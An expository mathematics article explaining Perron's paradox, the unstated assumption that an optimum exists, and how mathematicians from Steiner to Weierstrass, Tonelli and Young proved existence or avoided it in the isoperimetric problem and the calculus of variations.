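# Perron's paradox: the proof that 1 is the largest natural number

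## The argument, its origin and its hidden assumption

Perron's paradox is a short argument that seems to prove that 1 is the largest natural number. It is named after the German mathematician Oskar Perron (1880–1975). The method is to work out what the largest number would have to be like, find that only 1 fits, and conclude that 1 is the largest, which is false. Geometers once used the same method to find the figure with the most area, and people also use it to reason about a best curve, a best plan or an ideally rational agent. It depends on the often unstated premise that a best one exists.

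### The argument line by line

"Natural number" here means positive integer: 1, 2, 3 and so on.

1. Let N be the largest positive integer.
2. N² is a positive integer too, and no positive integer exceeds N, so N² ≤ N.
3. Every positive integer n satisfies n ≥ 1, and multiplying both sides by n gives n² ≥ n. So N² ≥ N.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give N² = N. Dividing by N gives N = 1.

Futility Closet, a website of curiosities, gives a shorter version of the same argument, by cases. Let N be the largest natural number. Then either N = 1 or N > 1. If N > 1, then N² > N, which contradicts N being the largest, so N = 1.

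The error is in line 1, which assumes that a largest positive integer exists. This assumption is easy to miss because "let N be" looks like mere naming. Lines 2 to 4 are valid for any N that fits the description in line 1, so they prove that *if* there is a largest positive integer, it is 1. This theorem is true but empty, because there is no largest positive integer. "If there is a largest positive integer, it is 7" is true for the same reason.

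Let L(n) mean "n is at least as large as every positive integer". The argument proves that, for every n, L(n) implies n = 1. The paradoxical conclusion, L(1), requires the further premise that L(n) holds for some n, which must then be 1. This premise, often unstated, is the *existence assumption* that the problem has an optimum, and it is false for the positive integers.

### Why squaring hides the fault

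Suppose line 2 had used N + 1 in place of N². Whatever N is, N + 1 is a larger positive integer, which contradicts line 1. The only conclusion anyone would draw is that there is no largest positive integer, and this is the usual proof of that fact.

Squaring produces the same contradiction for every number except 1, because 1² = 1. A reader who assumes that a largest number exists therefore concludes that it is 1. But the argument gives no reason to choose 1 except that squaring doesn't rule it out.

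The same reasoning with a different rule "proves" that 7 is the largest positive integer. The rule leaves 7 unchanged and adds 1 to every other number. Let N be the largest positive integer. If N is not 7, the rule turns it into N + 1, which is larger, a contradiction. Hence N = 7. This argument is exactly as good as Perron's, and by changing the exception we could "prove" that any positive integer is the largest.

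The two results are consistent if we read them as conditionals. Together they imply that a largest positive integer would have to be both 1 and 7, so there isn't one. The same comparison sometimes helps expose the fault in less obvious cases. If a second, equally legitimate rule singles out a different candidate, the optimum does not exist.

### Maximum, supremum and candidate

A *maximum* of a set is a member at least as large as every other member, and a *minimum* is one at least as small. The positive integers have no maximum because they grow without limit, but the paradox also arises with bounded quantities.

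The values of 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. All of them lie below 1, and none is the largest, because the next n always gives a larger one. The number 1 is their *supremum*, the smallest number that no value exceeds. No smaller number works. For example, the value at n = 101 exceeds 0.99. A supremum is *attained* if some member of the set equals it, in which case it is also the maximum. Here no member equals 1, so the set has a supremum but no maximum.

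Perron's trick works on this set too. Replacing n by n² turns 1 − 1/n into 1 − 1/n², which is larger for every n except n = 1. So if there is a largest value, it is the value at n = 1, which is 0, the smallest in the set. The original argument also picks the smallest member, the integer 1, so an argument of this kind can end at the worst member as easily as at a good one.

A *necessary condition* is a property that an optimum must have if one exists. For the largest positive integer, one such condition is that squaring does not increase it. A *candidate* is an object that meets the necessary conditions and so would be the optimum if one existed. In this argument, the candidate is 1. An *improvement step* is a rule that turns any object except the candidate into a better one, as squaring does here.

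In school calculus, for example, a student looking for the real number x at which x³ is largest may set the derivative, 3x², equal to zero and get x = 0. A zero derivative is a necessary condition for a maximum over all real numbers, and only x = 0 satisfies it. But x³ has no maximum, and it is larger at x = 1 than at x = 0. Having only one candidate is therefore no evidence that an optimum exists. The same is true in research mathematics. *A Palais-Smale type condition for optimal control problems* (2026) includes a problem in which only one way of steering a system satisfies the standard necessary conditions, though no optimal way exists.

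### What beats the rival?

An improvement step shows that for every rival of the candidate, there is something better. The candidate is the optimum only if no rival is better than it, but the step does not show this. Among the positive integers, squaring 7 gives the larger number 49, squaring 49 gives 2,401, and so on without end, but all these numbers are larger than 1.

Showing that a candidate itself beats every rival proves that it is optimal. If an argument shows only that each rival is beaten by some third object, which a fourth beats in turn, it still relies on the assumption that an optimum exists, and that assumption has to be proved.

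The slip feels natural because the inference is sound in a finite set. If we start from any rival and apply the improvement step repeatedly, each result is better than the one before, so the chain never returns to an earlier member. Since the set is finite, the chain must stop. It can stop only at the candidate, which is therefore better than the rival. Most everyday choices are among finitely many things, so one can safely pick the option that nothing improves on. Perron's argument cannot be made in such a set because its improvement step, squaring, is not always available. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, for example, squaring sends 11 to 121, which is outside the set.

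### Direct comparison: the best rectangle

Some problems with infinitely many rivals also have a proof that needs no existence assumption. Consider all rectangles with perimeter 20. The two sides of such a rectangle add up to 10, so we can write them as 5 + d and 5 − d, where d is at least 0 and less than 5. The area is

(5 + d)(5 − d) = 25 − d².

The 5 by 5 square has d = 0 and area 25. A 7 by 3 rectangle has d = 2 and area 21. Every rectangle other than the square has d greater than 0, so its area is less than 25, by an amount the formula gives. This is a *direct comparison*, a proof that the candidate itself is better than every alternative. It also proves that a best rectangle exists, by identifying one, so we never had to assume that.

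Jäger and Schupp derive the general form from the fact that no square of a real number is negative. For positive x and y,

0 ≤ (√x − √y)² = x + y − 2√(xy),

so √(xy) is at most (x + y)/2. If x and y have a fixed sum s, their product is then at most s²/4, with equality only when x = y. With s = 10 the bound is 25 again.

The problem of finding the *smallest* area among the same rectangles, those with perimeter 20, has no solution. A 9 by 1 rectangle has area 9, a 9.9 by 0.1 rectangle has area 0.99, and thinner ones have areas as close to 0 as we like. The *infimum* of these areas, the largest number that none of them falls below, is 0. No rectangle attains it, since a figure with no width is not a rectangle. The rectangles therefore have a maximum area but no minimum area, and we cannot tell this from the wording of the two questions.

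Improvement steps can help with direct comparison, depending on where they lead. Humenberger (2010), in *Das Quadrat als optimales Rechteck* ("The square as the optimal rectangle"), uses one to prove that among n non-negative numbers with a fixed sum, the product is largest when all are equal. The step replaces the smallest number, x, with the average of all the numbers, A, and lowers the largest, z, by the same amount to keep the sum fixed. The new pair is A and x + z − A. Its product exceeds that of the old pair by (A − x)(z − A), and neither factor is negative, so the overall product does not fall.

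For example, the numbers 2, 3 and 10 have average 5 and product 60. The first step replaces 2 by 5 and 10 by 7, which gives 5, 3 and 7 with product 105. The second replaces 3 by 5 and 7 by 5, which gives 5, 5 and 5 with product 125. Each step makes at least one more number equal to the average A, so after at most n − 1 steps every number equals A. The steps lead from any rival to the candidate without ever lowering the product, so they compare the two directly, in several stages. Repeated squaring, by contrast, moves every rival further from 1.

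Humenberger also proves the same theorem more briefly by assuming that a maximum exists, and considers this proof good enough for schools as long as the teacher points out the gap.

### Where the argument comes from

Perron's paradox was part of a discussion of Jakob Steiner's attempted proof that the circle encloses the most area for a given perimeter, according to *Oskar Perron*, a biography in MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' online history of mathematics. Humenberger explains that Steiner had shown only that any plane figure other than a circle can gain area while keeping its perimeter. This improvement step does not change the circle, just as squaring does not change 1.

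The biography does not name the publication. The most likely one is Perron's five-page paper *Zur Existenzfrage eines Maximums oder Minimums* (1913) ("On the question of the existence of a maximum or minimum"). It appeared in the annual report of the German Mathematical Society while Perron was teaching at Tübingen. The same volume has a two-page note with the same title about a hundred pages earlier, Sturm's *Zur Existenzfrage eines Maximums oder Minimums* (1913).

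MacTutor's *Sturm Rudolf* reports that the geometer Rudolf Sturm was taught at Breslau by Heinrich Schroeter, a former student of Steiner, and that he published a textbook on maxima and minima in elementary geometry in 1910. The shared title makes it plausible that Perron's paper was a reply to Sturm's note, but it doesn't establish this or show that Sturm had overlooked the problem. In the same year, Sturm's nine-page *Existenzbeweis des Punktes kleinster Entfernungssumme von vier gegebenen Punkten* (1913) proved that there is a point whose distances to four given points have the smallest sum.

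The paradox owes much of its later prominence to the analyst Laurence Chisholm Young. The obituary *Laurence Chisholm Young (1905–2000)* (2004) describes him as known especially for work on the calculus of variations, which is used to find a best curve or surface, whereas ordinary calculus is used to find a best number. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, Young called the paradox's implications "devastating". In his view, it means that we may no longer assume that a problem has a solution when we set out to solve it, as people have done since the beginnings of algebra with the phrase "Let x be the desired quantity".

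For algebra this seems too strong. Suppose we want the number whose square root is −2. Let x be that number; squaring both sides of √x = −2 gives x = 4. But the square root of 4 is 2, so there is no such number. The false assumption did no harm because a single substitution exposed it. A claimed optimum is much harder to check, because substituting it into the problem gives only its own value, and there may be infinitely many other candidates to compare it with. The warning therefore matters much more in Young's own field. Young was careful about it there, announcing a necessary condition "for an attained minimum" in the introduction to *Necessary Conditions in the Calculus of Variations*.

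## How to prove that an optimum exists: the case of the circle

The isoperimetric problem asks which closed curve of a given length encloses the greatest area. People have known since antiquity that the answer is the circle. A circle of length L has radius L/2π and therefore area L²/4π, so the theorem is that the area A inside any closed curve of length L satisfies

A ≤ L²/4π,

with equality only for the circle. For length 4 the bound is 4/π, about 1.273. A square of perimeter 4 has area 1, and a regular hexagon of perimeter 4 has area about 1.155.

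Jakob Steiner (1796–1863), the Swiss geometer whose reasoning Perron's paradox imitates, presented proofs of the theorem in 1841. The proofs assume that an optimum exists. That assumption is true here, and later mathematicians found several ways to prove it or do without it.

### Steiner's four-hinge proof

George Szekeres (2001) describes one of Steiner's proofs in *The Isoperimetric Problem*. The proof takes any closed curve that is not a circle and constructs another curve of the same length that encloses more area.

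1. If the curve has a dent, reflect the dented piece outwards across the straight line that bridges it. The length stays the same and the area grows. From here on we can suppose that the curve is convex, meaning that it has no dents.
2. Choose points A and B that divide the curve into two arcs of equal length. The line AB cuts the enclosed region into two parts. If one part is larger, replace the smaller part with the mirror image of the larger. The length stays the same and the area grows.
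3. If the two parts are equal, look for a point C on the curve where the angle ACB is not a right angle. There must be one, because the points with a right angle are exactly those on the circle with diameter AB. Keep the part that contains C and replace the other part with its mirror image, so that C has a mirror image C′.
4. Treat AC, CB, BC′ and C′A as four rigid rods with hinges at their ends, and the regions between the rods and the curve as rigid plates attached to the rods. Turn the hinges until the angles at C and C′ are right angles. The plates keep their areas. The triangle ACB has area ½ · AC · CB · sin C, which is largest at 90°, so it grows, and so does its mirror image.

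If a square has perimeter 4, with A and B at the midpoints of opposite sides and C at a corner, then AC is 0.5, CB is about 1.118 and the angle at C is about 63°. Opening this angle to 90° raises the triangle's area from 0.25 to about 0.28. The square becomes a hexagon with perimeter 4 and area about 1.059.

Siegel, in *A Historical Review of the Isoperimetric Theorem in 2-D*, points out that the hinge can sometimes push part of a plate across the line AB, a flaw that is easy to repair. The serious gap comes after the last step, when Steiner concludes that the circle encloses the most area. This conclusion needs the assumption that an optimum exists, because the steps show that a hexagon encloses more area than the square but never compare the square with the circle.

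### Why a bound on the areas is not enough

According to Göteborgs universitet's *Homework 2* (2019), a course sheet on differential geometry, Peter Lejeune Dirichlet, a colleague in Berlin, tried without success to convince Steiner that the constructions were not yet a proof. Dirichlet died in 1859, so Szekeres can't be right that the error went unnoticed for nearly half a century. Stammbach, in *A Letter of Hermann Amandus Schwarz on Isoperimetric Problems*, reports that several mathematicians criticized the proofs soon after they appeared.

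Steiner's defence was that the areas are bounded, so one of them must be the greatest. The first claim is true and easy to prove. On a closed curve of length 4, no point is more than 2 away from any other, so the curve fits inside a circle of radius 2 and encloses less than 4π, about 12.6. This bound does distinguish the problem from Perron's, since the positive integers have no upper bound.

But Karl Weierstrass, who taught Steiner's geometry in Berlin after Steiner's death, objected that an upper bound is not necessarily a maximum. The numbers 1 − 1/n have an upper bound but no maximum, and the same can happen with figures. Wiegert, in *The Sagacity of Circles*, mentions the problem of finding the convex figure of greatest area among those with perimeter less than 1. Every area is below 1/(4π), about 0.08, but none is the greatest, because any figure in the set can be enlarged slightly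 and still have perimeter less than 1.

A closer parallel is the set of all polygons of perimeter 4. *Polygons with a Fixed Perimeter and the Maximization of Area* (2026) proves that no polygon in such a set has the largest area, even though the areas are bounded and Steiner's defence therefore applies unchanged.

One way to see this is to compare two triangles with the same base and the same perimeter. The one whose other two sides are closer in length has the greater area. By Heron's formula, if the base is b, the other sides are x and y, and half the perimeter is s, the squared area is s(s − b)(s − x)(s − y). The last two factors add up to b, so their product is larger when they are closer together, just as with the rectangles of perimeter 20.

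Take any convex polygon, with neighbouring corners P, Q and R. Put an extra corner M on the side PQ so that MQ and QR have different lengths. Then move Q to the point that makes these two sides equal without changing their sum. This enlarges the triangle MQR, so the new polygon has the same perimeter, more area and one more side.

A regular polygon with n sides and perimeter 4 has area 4/(n tan(π/n)), which is about 1.155 for 6 sides, 1.244 for 12 and 1.2728 for 100. As n grows, the area approaches 4/π but never reaches it. The circle with perimeter 4 has this area, but it isn't a polygon.

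### Compactness

The set of polygons does not contain the limit of every convergent sequence of polygons. A set is *compact* if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. By a standard theorem, a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum.

To prove it, choose a sequence of members whose values approach the supremum. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a member m. By continuity, the values along that subsequence converge to the value at m. So the value at m equals the supremum, and m is a maximum. (If the values had no bound, we could choose the sequence so that they grew forever, but along the subsequence they would still have to converge to the value at m, which is impossible.)

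A set of objects described by a fixed number of coordinates is compact if it is bounded and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Weierstrass could therefore use the theorem for polygons with a fixed number of sides, since a polygon with n corners is described by 2n coordinates. If we put the first corner at the origin and fix the perimeter at 4, every other corner lies within distance 2 of the origin, so the set is bounded. To keep the limits in the set, we allow corners to coincide and angles to be 180°. We can consider only convex polygons, because filling a dent adds area and shortens the perimeter. Area depends continuously on the coordinates, so for each n, some polygon with at most n sides has the largest area.

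Now Steiner's reasoning is sound. Suppose the allowed number of sides is even, and consider a best polygon.

- It has the full number of sides, because otherwise adding a corner, as above, would give a larger polygon.
- Its sides are equal, because if two neighbouring sides differed, we could move the corner between them and gain area.
- Two opposite corners A and B therefore split the perimeter in half. If any other corner C did not have a right angle ACB, the four-hinge construction would give a larger polygon with no more sides. So all the corners lie on one circle, and the polygon is regular.

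Goethe-Universität Frankfurt's *Creative Challenge Aufgabe* (2025) is a contest task in which students must prove that the regular polygon is best for every n. They may assume that a best polygon exists. This is fair because the assumption is true and explicit.

A limit extends the result from polygons to curves. If we place an even number of corners along any closed curve of length 4, closer and closer together, the polygons they form have perimeter at most 4, so their areas are below 4/π. These areas approach the area inside the curve, which is therefore at most 4/π. The circle of length 4 encloses exactly 4/π, so it is a maximum.

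Taking the limit weakens "less than" to "at most", so another curve might still enclose as much area as the circle. Steiner's construction rules this out. If a curve other than the circle enclosed 4/π, the construction would turn it into a curve of the same length that encloses more than 4/π, and we have just proved that no such curve exists.

Compactness proves that an optimum exists without identifying it, so we still need necessary conditions to find it. The theorem is harder to apply directly to curves than to polygons, because length is not continuous for curves in general. A staircase between opposite corners of a unit square has length 2 however small its steps are, but as the steps shrink it approaches the diagonal, whose length is about 1.414. Restricting the set to convex figures avoids this problem. Siegel credits Wilhelm Blaschke with the first proof that compactness can complete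 Steiner's argument, and notes that such proofs lie outside elementary geometry.

### A direct comparison with the circle

The second repair avoids the existence assumption by connecting every other figure to the circle through a chain of comparisons. A small example is Hermann Amandus Schwarz's proof that the equilateral triangle has the greatest area of all triangles with a given perimeter. Schwarz, a pupil of Weierstrass, gave the proof in an 1884 letter, which Stammbach prints, and used a single intermediate triangle.

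A triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10 has a perimeter of 24, so the equilateral triangle to compare it with has sides of 8. If we keep the middle side, 9, as the base, we can build a triangle with the same perimeter and one side of 8, which makes its sides 7, 8 and 9. This triangle shares the side 9 with the original and the side 8 with the equilateral triangle, so the fact about triangles with a common base applies twice. The area grows from about 22.4 to 26.8 to 27.7. The same construction works for every triangle that isn't equilateral, and it doesn't assume that a largest triangle exists.

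Friedrich Edler, who had begun studying mathematics only in 1877, did this for the circle. Stammbach reports that Edler gave a rigorous proof in 1879 and a simplified one in 1882. One lemma is that, among polygons with 2n sides and a given perimeter, the regular one has the greatest area. Edler shows that for every polygon there is a circle with a smaller circumference and a larger area. The proof therefore goes from any curve to a polygon that nearly fills it, then to a regular polygon, and finally to the circle.

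Siegel gives a later direct comparison, first found by Gary Lawlor, in enough detail to follow here. Let F be a convex figure with perimeter 4.

1. Mark 12 points along the boundary so that each is a third of a unit from the next, measured along the curve. Join neighbouring points to form a polygon G. Its sides are at most 1/3 long, since a straight line is the shortest path.
2. Draw a regular polygon H with 12 sides of length 1/3. Lines from its centre to its corners cut it into 12 equal triangles, each with an angle of 30° at the centre.
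3. From each corner of G, draw a ray parallel to the line from the matching corner of H to its centre. Where two neighbouring rays meet, they form a triangle with a side of G as its base and an angle of 30° opposite.
4. Among triangles with the same base and the same opposite angle, the isosceles one is the largest. So each triangle on a side of G is no larger than a triangle of H, which is isosceles and has a base at least as long.
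5. The triangles on the sides of G together cover G. (If two neighbouring rays do not meet, the triangle shrinks to a side, and Siegel proves that the others still cover everything.) So the area of G is at most the area of H, about 1.244.

As the number of points grows, the area of G approaches that of F and the area of H approaches 4/π. The comparison holds for every F, whether or not an optimum exists.

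The drawback is that we must know the candidate beforehand and find an argument that leads from every rival to it, which can be difficult. Siegel reports that in the mid-1960s many people believed nobody had found an elementary geometric proof, and quotes the textbook author Kazarinoff's opinion that "None is expected to be found". Yet the title of Edler's 1882 paper describes it as a completion of Steiner's elementary proofs.

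### Repeating the improvement

The third repair keeps Steiner's improvement steps and proves that repeating them leads to the circle. It suits another of his constructions, symmetrization, which keeps the area fixed and shortens the perimeter. Wiegert explains that finding the shortest perimeter for a given area is equivalent to finding the largest area for a given perimeter. If some figure had the same area as a circle but a shorter perimeter, we could shrink the circle to that perimeter. The circle would then have less area than the figure, contradicting the theorem that the circle has the largest area for its perimeter. The proof of the converse is similar.

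We symmetrize a convex figure about a line by cutting the figure into very thin strips perpendicular to the line and sliding each strip along its length until its midpoint lies on the line. The strips keep their lengths and widths, so the area stays the same. The perimeter becomes shorter unless the figure was already symmetric about that line or a parallel one. In *La symétrisation de Steiner*, Legrand traces the method to Steiner in 1838 and notes that Joseph Gergonne had used it briefly in 1814.

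We start with an isosceles right triangle of area 1. Centring the strips on its longest side produces a rhombus. Strips parallel to a side of the rhombus turn it into a rectangle, and strips at 22.5° to the rectangle's shorter side turn that into a hexagon. The last column shows each figure's area when rescaled to perimeter 4.

| Figure | Perimeter at area 1 | Area at perimeter 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 4.83 | 0.69 |
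| Rhombus | 4.47 | 0.80 |
| Rectangle | 4.02 | 0.99 |
| Hexagon | 3.75 | 1.14 |
| Circle | 3.54 | 1.27 |

A falling perimeter does not by itself prove that the figures approach a circle. The rhombus is already symmetric about both its diagonals, so using only those two axes would give the same rhombus forever. Steiner addressed this problem of choosing axes. Holman (2022), in *Isoperimetric Properties of the Circle*, retraces his argument that the diameters of the figure approach equality, and do so quickly if each axis is chosen to lengthen the smallest diameter and shorten the largest.

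A complete proof must show that some sequence of axes makes the figures converge to a circle, and that their perimeters converge to its circumference. The theorem then follows without assuming that an optimum exists, because the area never changes and the perimeter never rises, so the original perimeter is at least that of the circle. Eduard Study and Constantin Carathéodory (1910) gave convergence proofs of this kind in the eight-page paper *Zwei Beweise des Satzes, daß der Kreis unter allen Figuren gleichen Umfanges* ("Two proofs of the theorem that the circle, among all figures of equal perimeter").

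### How much was missing from Steiner's proof?

The historian of mathematics Viktor Blåsjö argues, with good reason, that Steiner's proofs are essentially complete. Steiner found the improvement steps, which are the hard part, and with symmetrization he also described how repeating them leads to the circle. A proof of convergence was still missing, but it needed more careful language about limits, not a new geometric construction. Edler's title also presents his work as completing Steiner's proofs, not replacing them. On this view, Perron's comparison is unfair, because more care about limits could not turn the argument about squaring into a proof that 1 is the largest integer.

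Siegel calls Steiner's proof "fundamentally incomplete". This is right for the four-hinge proof as Szekeres presents it, which has the same gap as Perron's argument. The polygons refute Steiner's defence. Blåsjö's view is much more convincing for symmetrization, where the missing part was short. But it was still missing, and the rhombus shows that convergence can fail if we choose the axes badly.

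Steiner's argument and the one Perron set beside it differ in where the improvements lead. Suitable symmetrizations bring any convex figure closer to the circle, so the circle is at least as good as the original figure. In Perron's argument, squaring 2 repeatedly gives 4, 16, 256 and so on, which move away from 1.

Siegel has a geometric example in which the improvement argument gives the wrong answer even though the quantity is bounded. Let AB be a segment of length 1, and draw a parallel line at distance 1 from it. We want the point D on this line that makes the angle ADB as small as possible. Let C be the point on the line opposite the middle of AB. The improvement step doubles a point's distance from C, which makes the angle smaller for every point except C itself. At distances 1, 2 and 4 from C, the angles are about 29.7°, 11.9° and 3.4°, and with further doubling they approach 0° without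 reaching it. If a best point existed, it would have to be C, but the angle at C is about 53°, the largest on the line.

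## What to do when there may be no optimum: calculus of variations and optimization

For the circle, the existence assumption was true and mathematicians only had to prove it. In the calculus of variations it is often false. This subject looks for the function that makes an integral as small as possible. In the simplest case, the task is to choose a function y(x) with fixed values at the two ends of an interval so as to minimize

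J(y) = ∫ f(x, y, y′) dx,

where y′ is the slope of y and f is a known formula. The integral may stand for a length, a travel time or an energy. Here we can call it the cost.

### The Euler–Lagrange equation

Suppose that y is a minimizer. Add to it t times a smooth function h that is zero at both ends. The new function has the right end values, so it can't cost less than y. The cost J(y + th) is therefore an ordinary function of the number t with its minimum at t = 0, and its derivative there is zero. Integration by parts turns this into

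∫ (∂f/∂y − d/dx ∂f/∂y′) h dx = 0.

This holds for every h. If the expression in brackets were positive on some short stretch, we could choose an h that is positive there and zero elsewhere, and the integral would be positive. A negative stretch is impossible for the same reason, so the bracket is zero everywhere:

d/dx (∂f/∂y′) = ∂f/∂y.

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation, which goes back to Leonhard Euler's 1744 book. Its derivation begins with "suppose that y is a minimizer", just as Perron's begins with "let N be the largest". The equation is a necessary condition, so a function that satisfies it is only a candidate for a minimizer.

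### The deductive method

The mathematician Francis Clarke sets out a sound procedure, the deductive method, in the lecture slides *Error and fallacy in control*:

1. Prove that a solution exists.
2. Apply correct necessary conditions.
3. Eliminate and compare candidates until one is left.

Leaving out step 1, the proof that an optimum exists, is Perron's error. Clarke considers it especially common in optimal control, the study of how best to steer a system over time. A real system may have a stable state only because of something the formula leaves out, so it is a poor defence to say, as people sometimes do, that the problem models something real.

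The Italian mathematician Leonida Tonelli introduced the standard way of carrying out step 1 between 1911 and 1915, as Torres (2002) recounts in *Carathéodory-Equivalence, Noether Theorems, and Tonelli Full-Regularity in the Calculus of Variations*. Rodrigues and Torres (2005), in *Generalized splines in R^n and optimal control*, state a version of the resulting theorem. For a smooth f, a minimizer exists if at least one allowed function has finite cost and two conditions hold:

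- **Growth.** The cost f is at least θ(|y′|), where θ is a function that is bounded below and θ(r)/r tends to infinity as r grows. A cost of y′² passes this test, but a cost of |y′| does not.
- **Convexity.** For fixed x and y, the cost of the average of two slopes is never more than the average of their costs.

The growth condition prevents jumps. Take f = y² + |y′| on [0, 1], with y(0) = 0 and y(1) = 1. Any such function rises by at least 1 in total, so the integral of |y′| is at least 1. The integral of y² is positive, so the integral of f is always greater than 1. But for a function that stays at 0 until x = 1 − 1/n and then rises linearly to 1, the integral of f is 1 + 1/(3n). The infimum is therefore 1, and no function attains it, because the function would have to jump from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

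The convexity condition prevents endless zigzags by ensuring that, as far as the slope is concerned, alternating between two slopes doesn't make the quantity being minimized any smaller than keeping to their average. Without this condition, ever finer zigzags can make that quantity smaller than any smooth path does.

Both conditions hold for f = y² + y′². With the same end values, the Euler–Lagrange equation y″ = y has only one solution, y = sinh x / sinh 1. The integral is about 1.313 for this function, slightly less than the 1.333 for the straight line. A minimizer exists and there is only one candidate, so it seems the candidate must be the minimizer.

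One gap remains. In *Lipschitzian Regularity of the Minimizing Trajectories for Nonlinear Optimal Control Problems*, Torres explains that the existence theory has to admit functions with unbounded slopes, while the standard necessary conditions assume bounded ones. The true minimizer may therefore be missing from the list of candidates. Rodrigues and Torres give an example with the cost

(y³ − x²)² y′¹⁴ + εy′²

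on [0, 1], where y(0) = 0 and y(1) = k. It meets both of Tonelli's conditions. For certain values of k and ε, the only minimizer is y = kx^(2/3), whose slope grows without limit near x = 0. There ∂f/∂y grows like x^(−4/3), which has no finite integral, so the Euler–Lagrange equation fails. Anyone who compared only solutions of the equation would miss the minimizer, even after correctly proving that it exists.

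If |∂f/∂y| + |∂f/∂y′| is also at most c|f| + k for some constants c and k, every minimizer has bounded slopes and satisfies the necessary conditions. The bound holds for y² + y′² because 2|y| + 2|y′| is never more than y² + y′² + 2. So sinh x / sinh 1 is the minimizer.

### The sawtooth: a candidate that is locally the worst

Now consider

J(y) = ∫ (y² + (y′² − 1)²) dx over [0, 1], with y(0) = y(1) = 0.

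The first term penalizes distance from zero, and the second penalizes any slope other than +1 or −1. The Euler–Lagrange equation is

d/dx [4y′(y′² − 1)] = 2y.

The function y = 0 makes both sides zero, so it is a solution. Its cost is (0 − 1)² = 1.

It is also the only solution with a continuous slope. Along any such solution, y² + 2y′² − 3y′⁴ stays constant. Suppose a solution leaves zero with slope p > 0. If p² is more than 1/3, the slope keeps growing and the solution never returns to zero. Otherwise it peaks at height p√(2 − 3p²), which is at least p. Since its slope on the way up is at most p, it must travel a horizontal distance of at least 1 to reach the peak, so it can't be back at zero by x = 1. The same argument applies to solutions that start downwards.

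The function y = 0 is not the minimizer, although someone who assumed that a minimizer exists would now conclude that it is. A sawtooth with n equal teeth and slopes +1 and −1 gives the functional a smaller value. The second term of the functional is zero for this sawtooth. Each tooth has width 1/n and height 1/(2n), and the integral of y² over it is 1/(12n³). The total over all n teeth is therefore 1/(12n²), which is about 0.083 for one tooth and 0.0008 for ten.

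The cost is never negative, so its infimum is 0. To attain it, a function would have to be zero everywhere and yet have slope +1 or −1 almost everywhere, which is impossible. The growth condition holds here, since the cost grows like y′⁴, but convexity fails: slopes +1 and −1 are free while their average, 0, costs 1. (Rounding the corners of the sawtooth changes its cost as little as we like, so insisting on smooth functions doesn't help.)

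The candidate is even worse than this suggests. If we multiply out the square, the cost becomes

J(y) = 1 + ∫ (y² − 2y′² + y′⁴) dx.

Because y starts at zero, the integral of y² is at most the integral of y′². Hence

J(y) ≤ 1 − ∫ y′²(1 − y′²) dx.

If all the slopes lie strictly between −1 and 1, the last integral is positive unless y = 0. So among these functions, y = 0 gives the highest value of the functional. A single tooth with slopes of ±1/2, for example, gives about 0.58. The function found in the search for a minimum is therefore a local maximum, much as the number Perron's argument gives as the largest positive integer is the smallest.

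A second necessary condition exposes the error in this case. Weierstrass's condition, which Young states alongside Euler's, is that for every number z,

f(x, y, y′ + z) − f(x, y, y′) − z ∂f/∂y′ ≥ 0.

At y = 0 with z = 1, the left side is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, so the candidate fails. It was the only candidate with a continuous slope, so no function with a continuous slope is a minimizer.

But extra necessary conditions can't replace a proof of existence. Suppose we want to minimize the integral of (1 + y)y′² over [0, 1], with y(0) = 0 and y(1) = 3. The only smooth solution of the Euler–Lagrange equation is y = (7x + 1)^(2/3) − 1, which gives (14/3)², or about 21.8. It passes Weierstrass's test, and it gives a smaller value than any other curve that stays above −1. To see this, set w = (1 + y)^(3/2). The integral becomes 4/9 of the integral of w′², where w goes from 1 to 8, and the straight line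 w = 7x + 1 minimizes it.

When y is below −1, however, the factor 1 + y is negative, so steep slopes reduce the cost. Suppose that a function drops to −3 in the first third of the interval, zigzags between −2 and −4 with slopes ±M in the second, and climbs to 3 in the last. The two outer thirds contribute about 95 to the cost, whatever M is, and the middle third contributes at most −M²/3. Since M can be arbitrarily large, the cost has no lower bound. Testing only the candidate and functions close to it could not have revealed this.

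### Weierstrass's objection to Dirichlet's principle

Dirichlet, who had tried to convince Steiner that an existence proof was missing, made the same assumption in an 1856 lecture course. He wanted to prove that Laplace's equation, which describes steady temperatures, has a solution inside a region for any continuous values on the boundary. He took it as obvious that at least one of the smooth functions with the given boundary values minimizes the integral of the squared partial derivatives. Laplace's equation is the Euler–Lagrange equation of this integral, so a minimizer solves it. Bernhard Riemann later used the argument widely and named it Dirichlet's principle.

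Weierstrass (1870), in *Über das sogenannte Dirichlet'sche Princip* ("On the so-called Dirichlet principle"), replied that Dirichlet's assumptions guarantee only an infimum, which the integral may approach without reaching. The counterexample was

J(y) = ∫ x²y′² dx over [−1, 1],

with different values at the two ends, say y(−1) = −1 and y(1) = 1. The notes *Dirichlet's Principle* use a simple sequence of functions, which equal −1 up to x = −1/n, rise in a straight line to 1 at x = 1/n, and stay there. They cost 2/(3n), so the infimum is 0. A function with a continuous slope and cost 0 would have slope 0 everywhere, so it would be constant and could not have different end values. Convexity holds in this problem, but growth fails at x = 0, where even the steepest slope is free.

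Unlike the sawtooth, this example has no candidate solution, so a careful solver would at least notice that something was wrong. The Euler–Lagrange equation requires x²y′ to be constant. That constant is 0 because x²y′ is 0 at x = 0, so y′ must be 0 everywhere else too. Then y would be constant, which is impossible because its end values differ.

Weierstrass's example refutes Dirichlet's inference but not the theorem. Weierstrass used a different integral from Dirichlet's (Diagonal Argument, *Weierstrass's Smackdown of Dirichlet's Principle*, 2020). In 1899 David Hilbert proved a version of Dirichlet's principle that was strong enough for its applications.

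### Relaxation: enlarging the set of functions

If a problem has no optimum, one option is *relaxation*, which means adding new candidates until an optimum exists. In connection with this proof, Hilbert remarked that every problem in the calculus of variations has a solution if we interpret "solution" suitably. Young, who called the theory of necessary conditions "naive" when it lacked existence proofs, found such an interpretation in the 1930s. According to *Laurence Chisholm Young (1905–2000)*, the idea came from cycling uphill in zigzags and tacking against the wind in a sailing boat.

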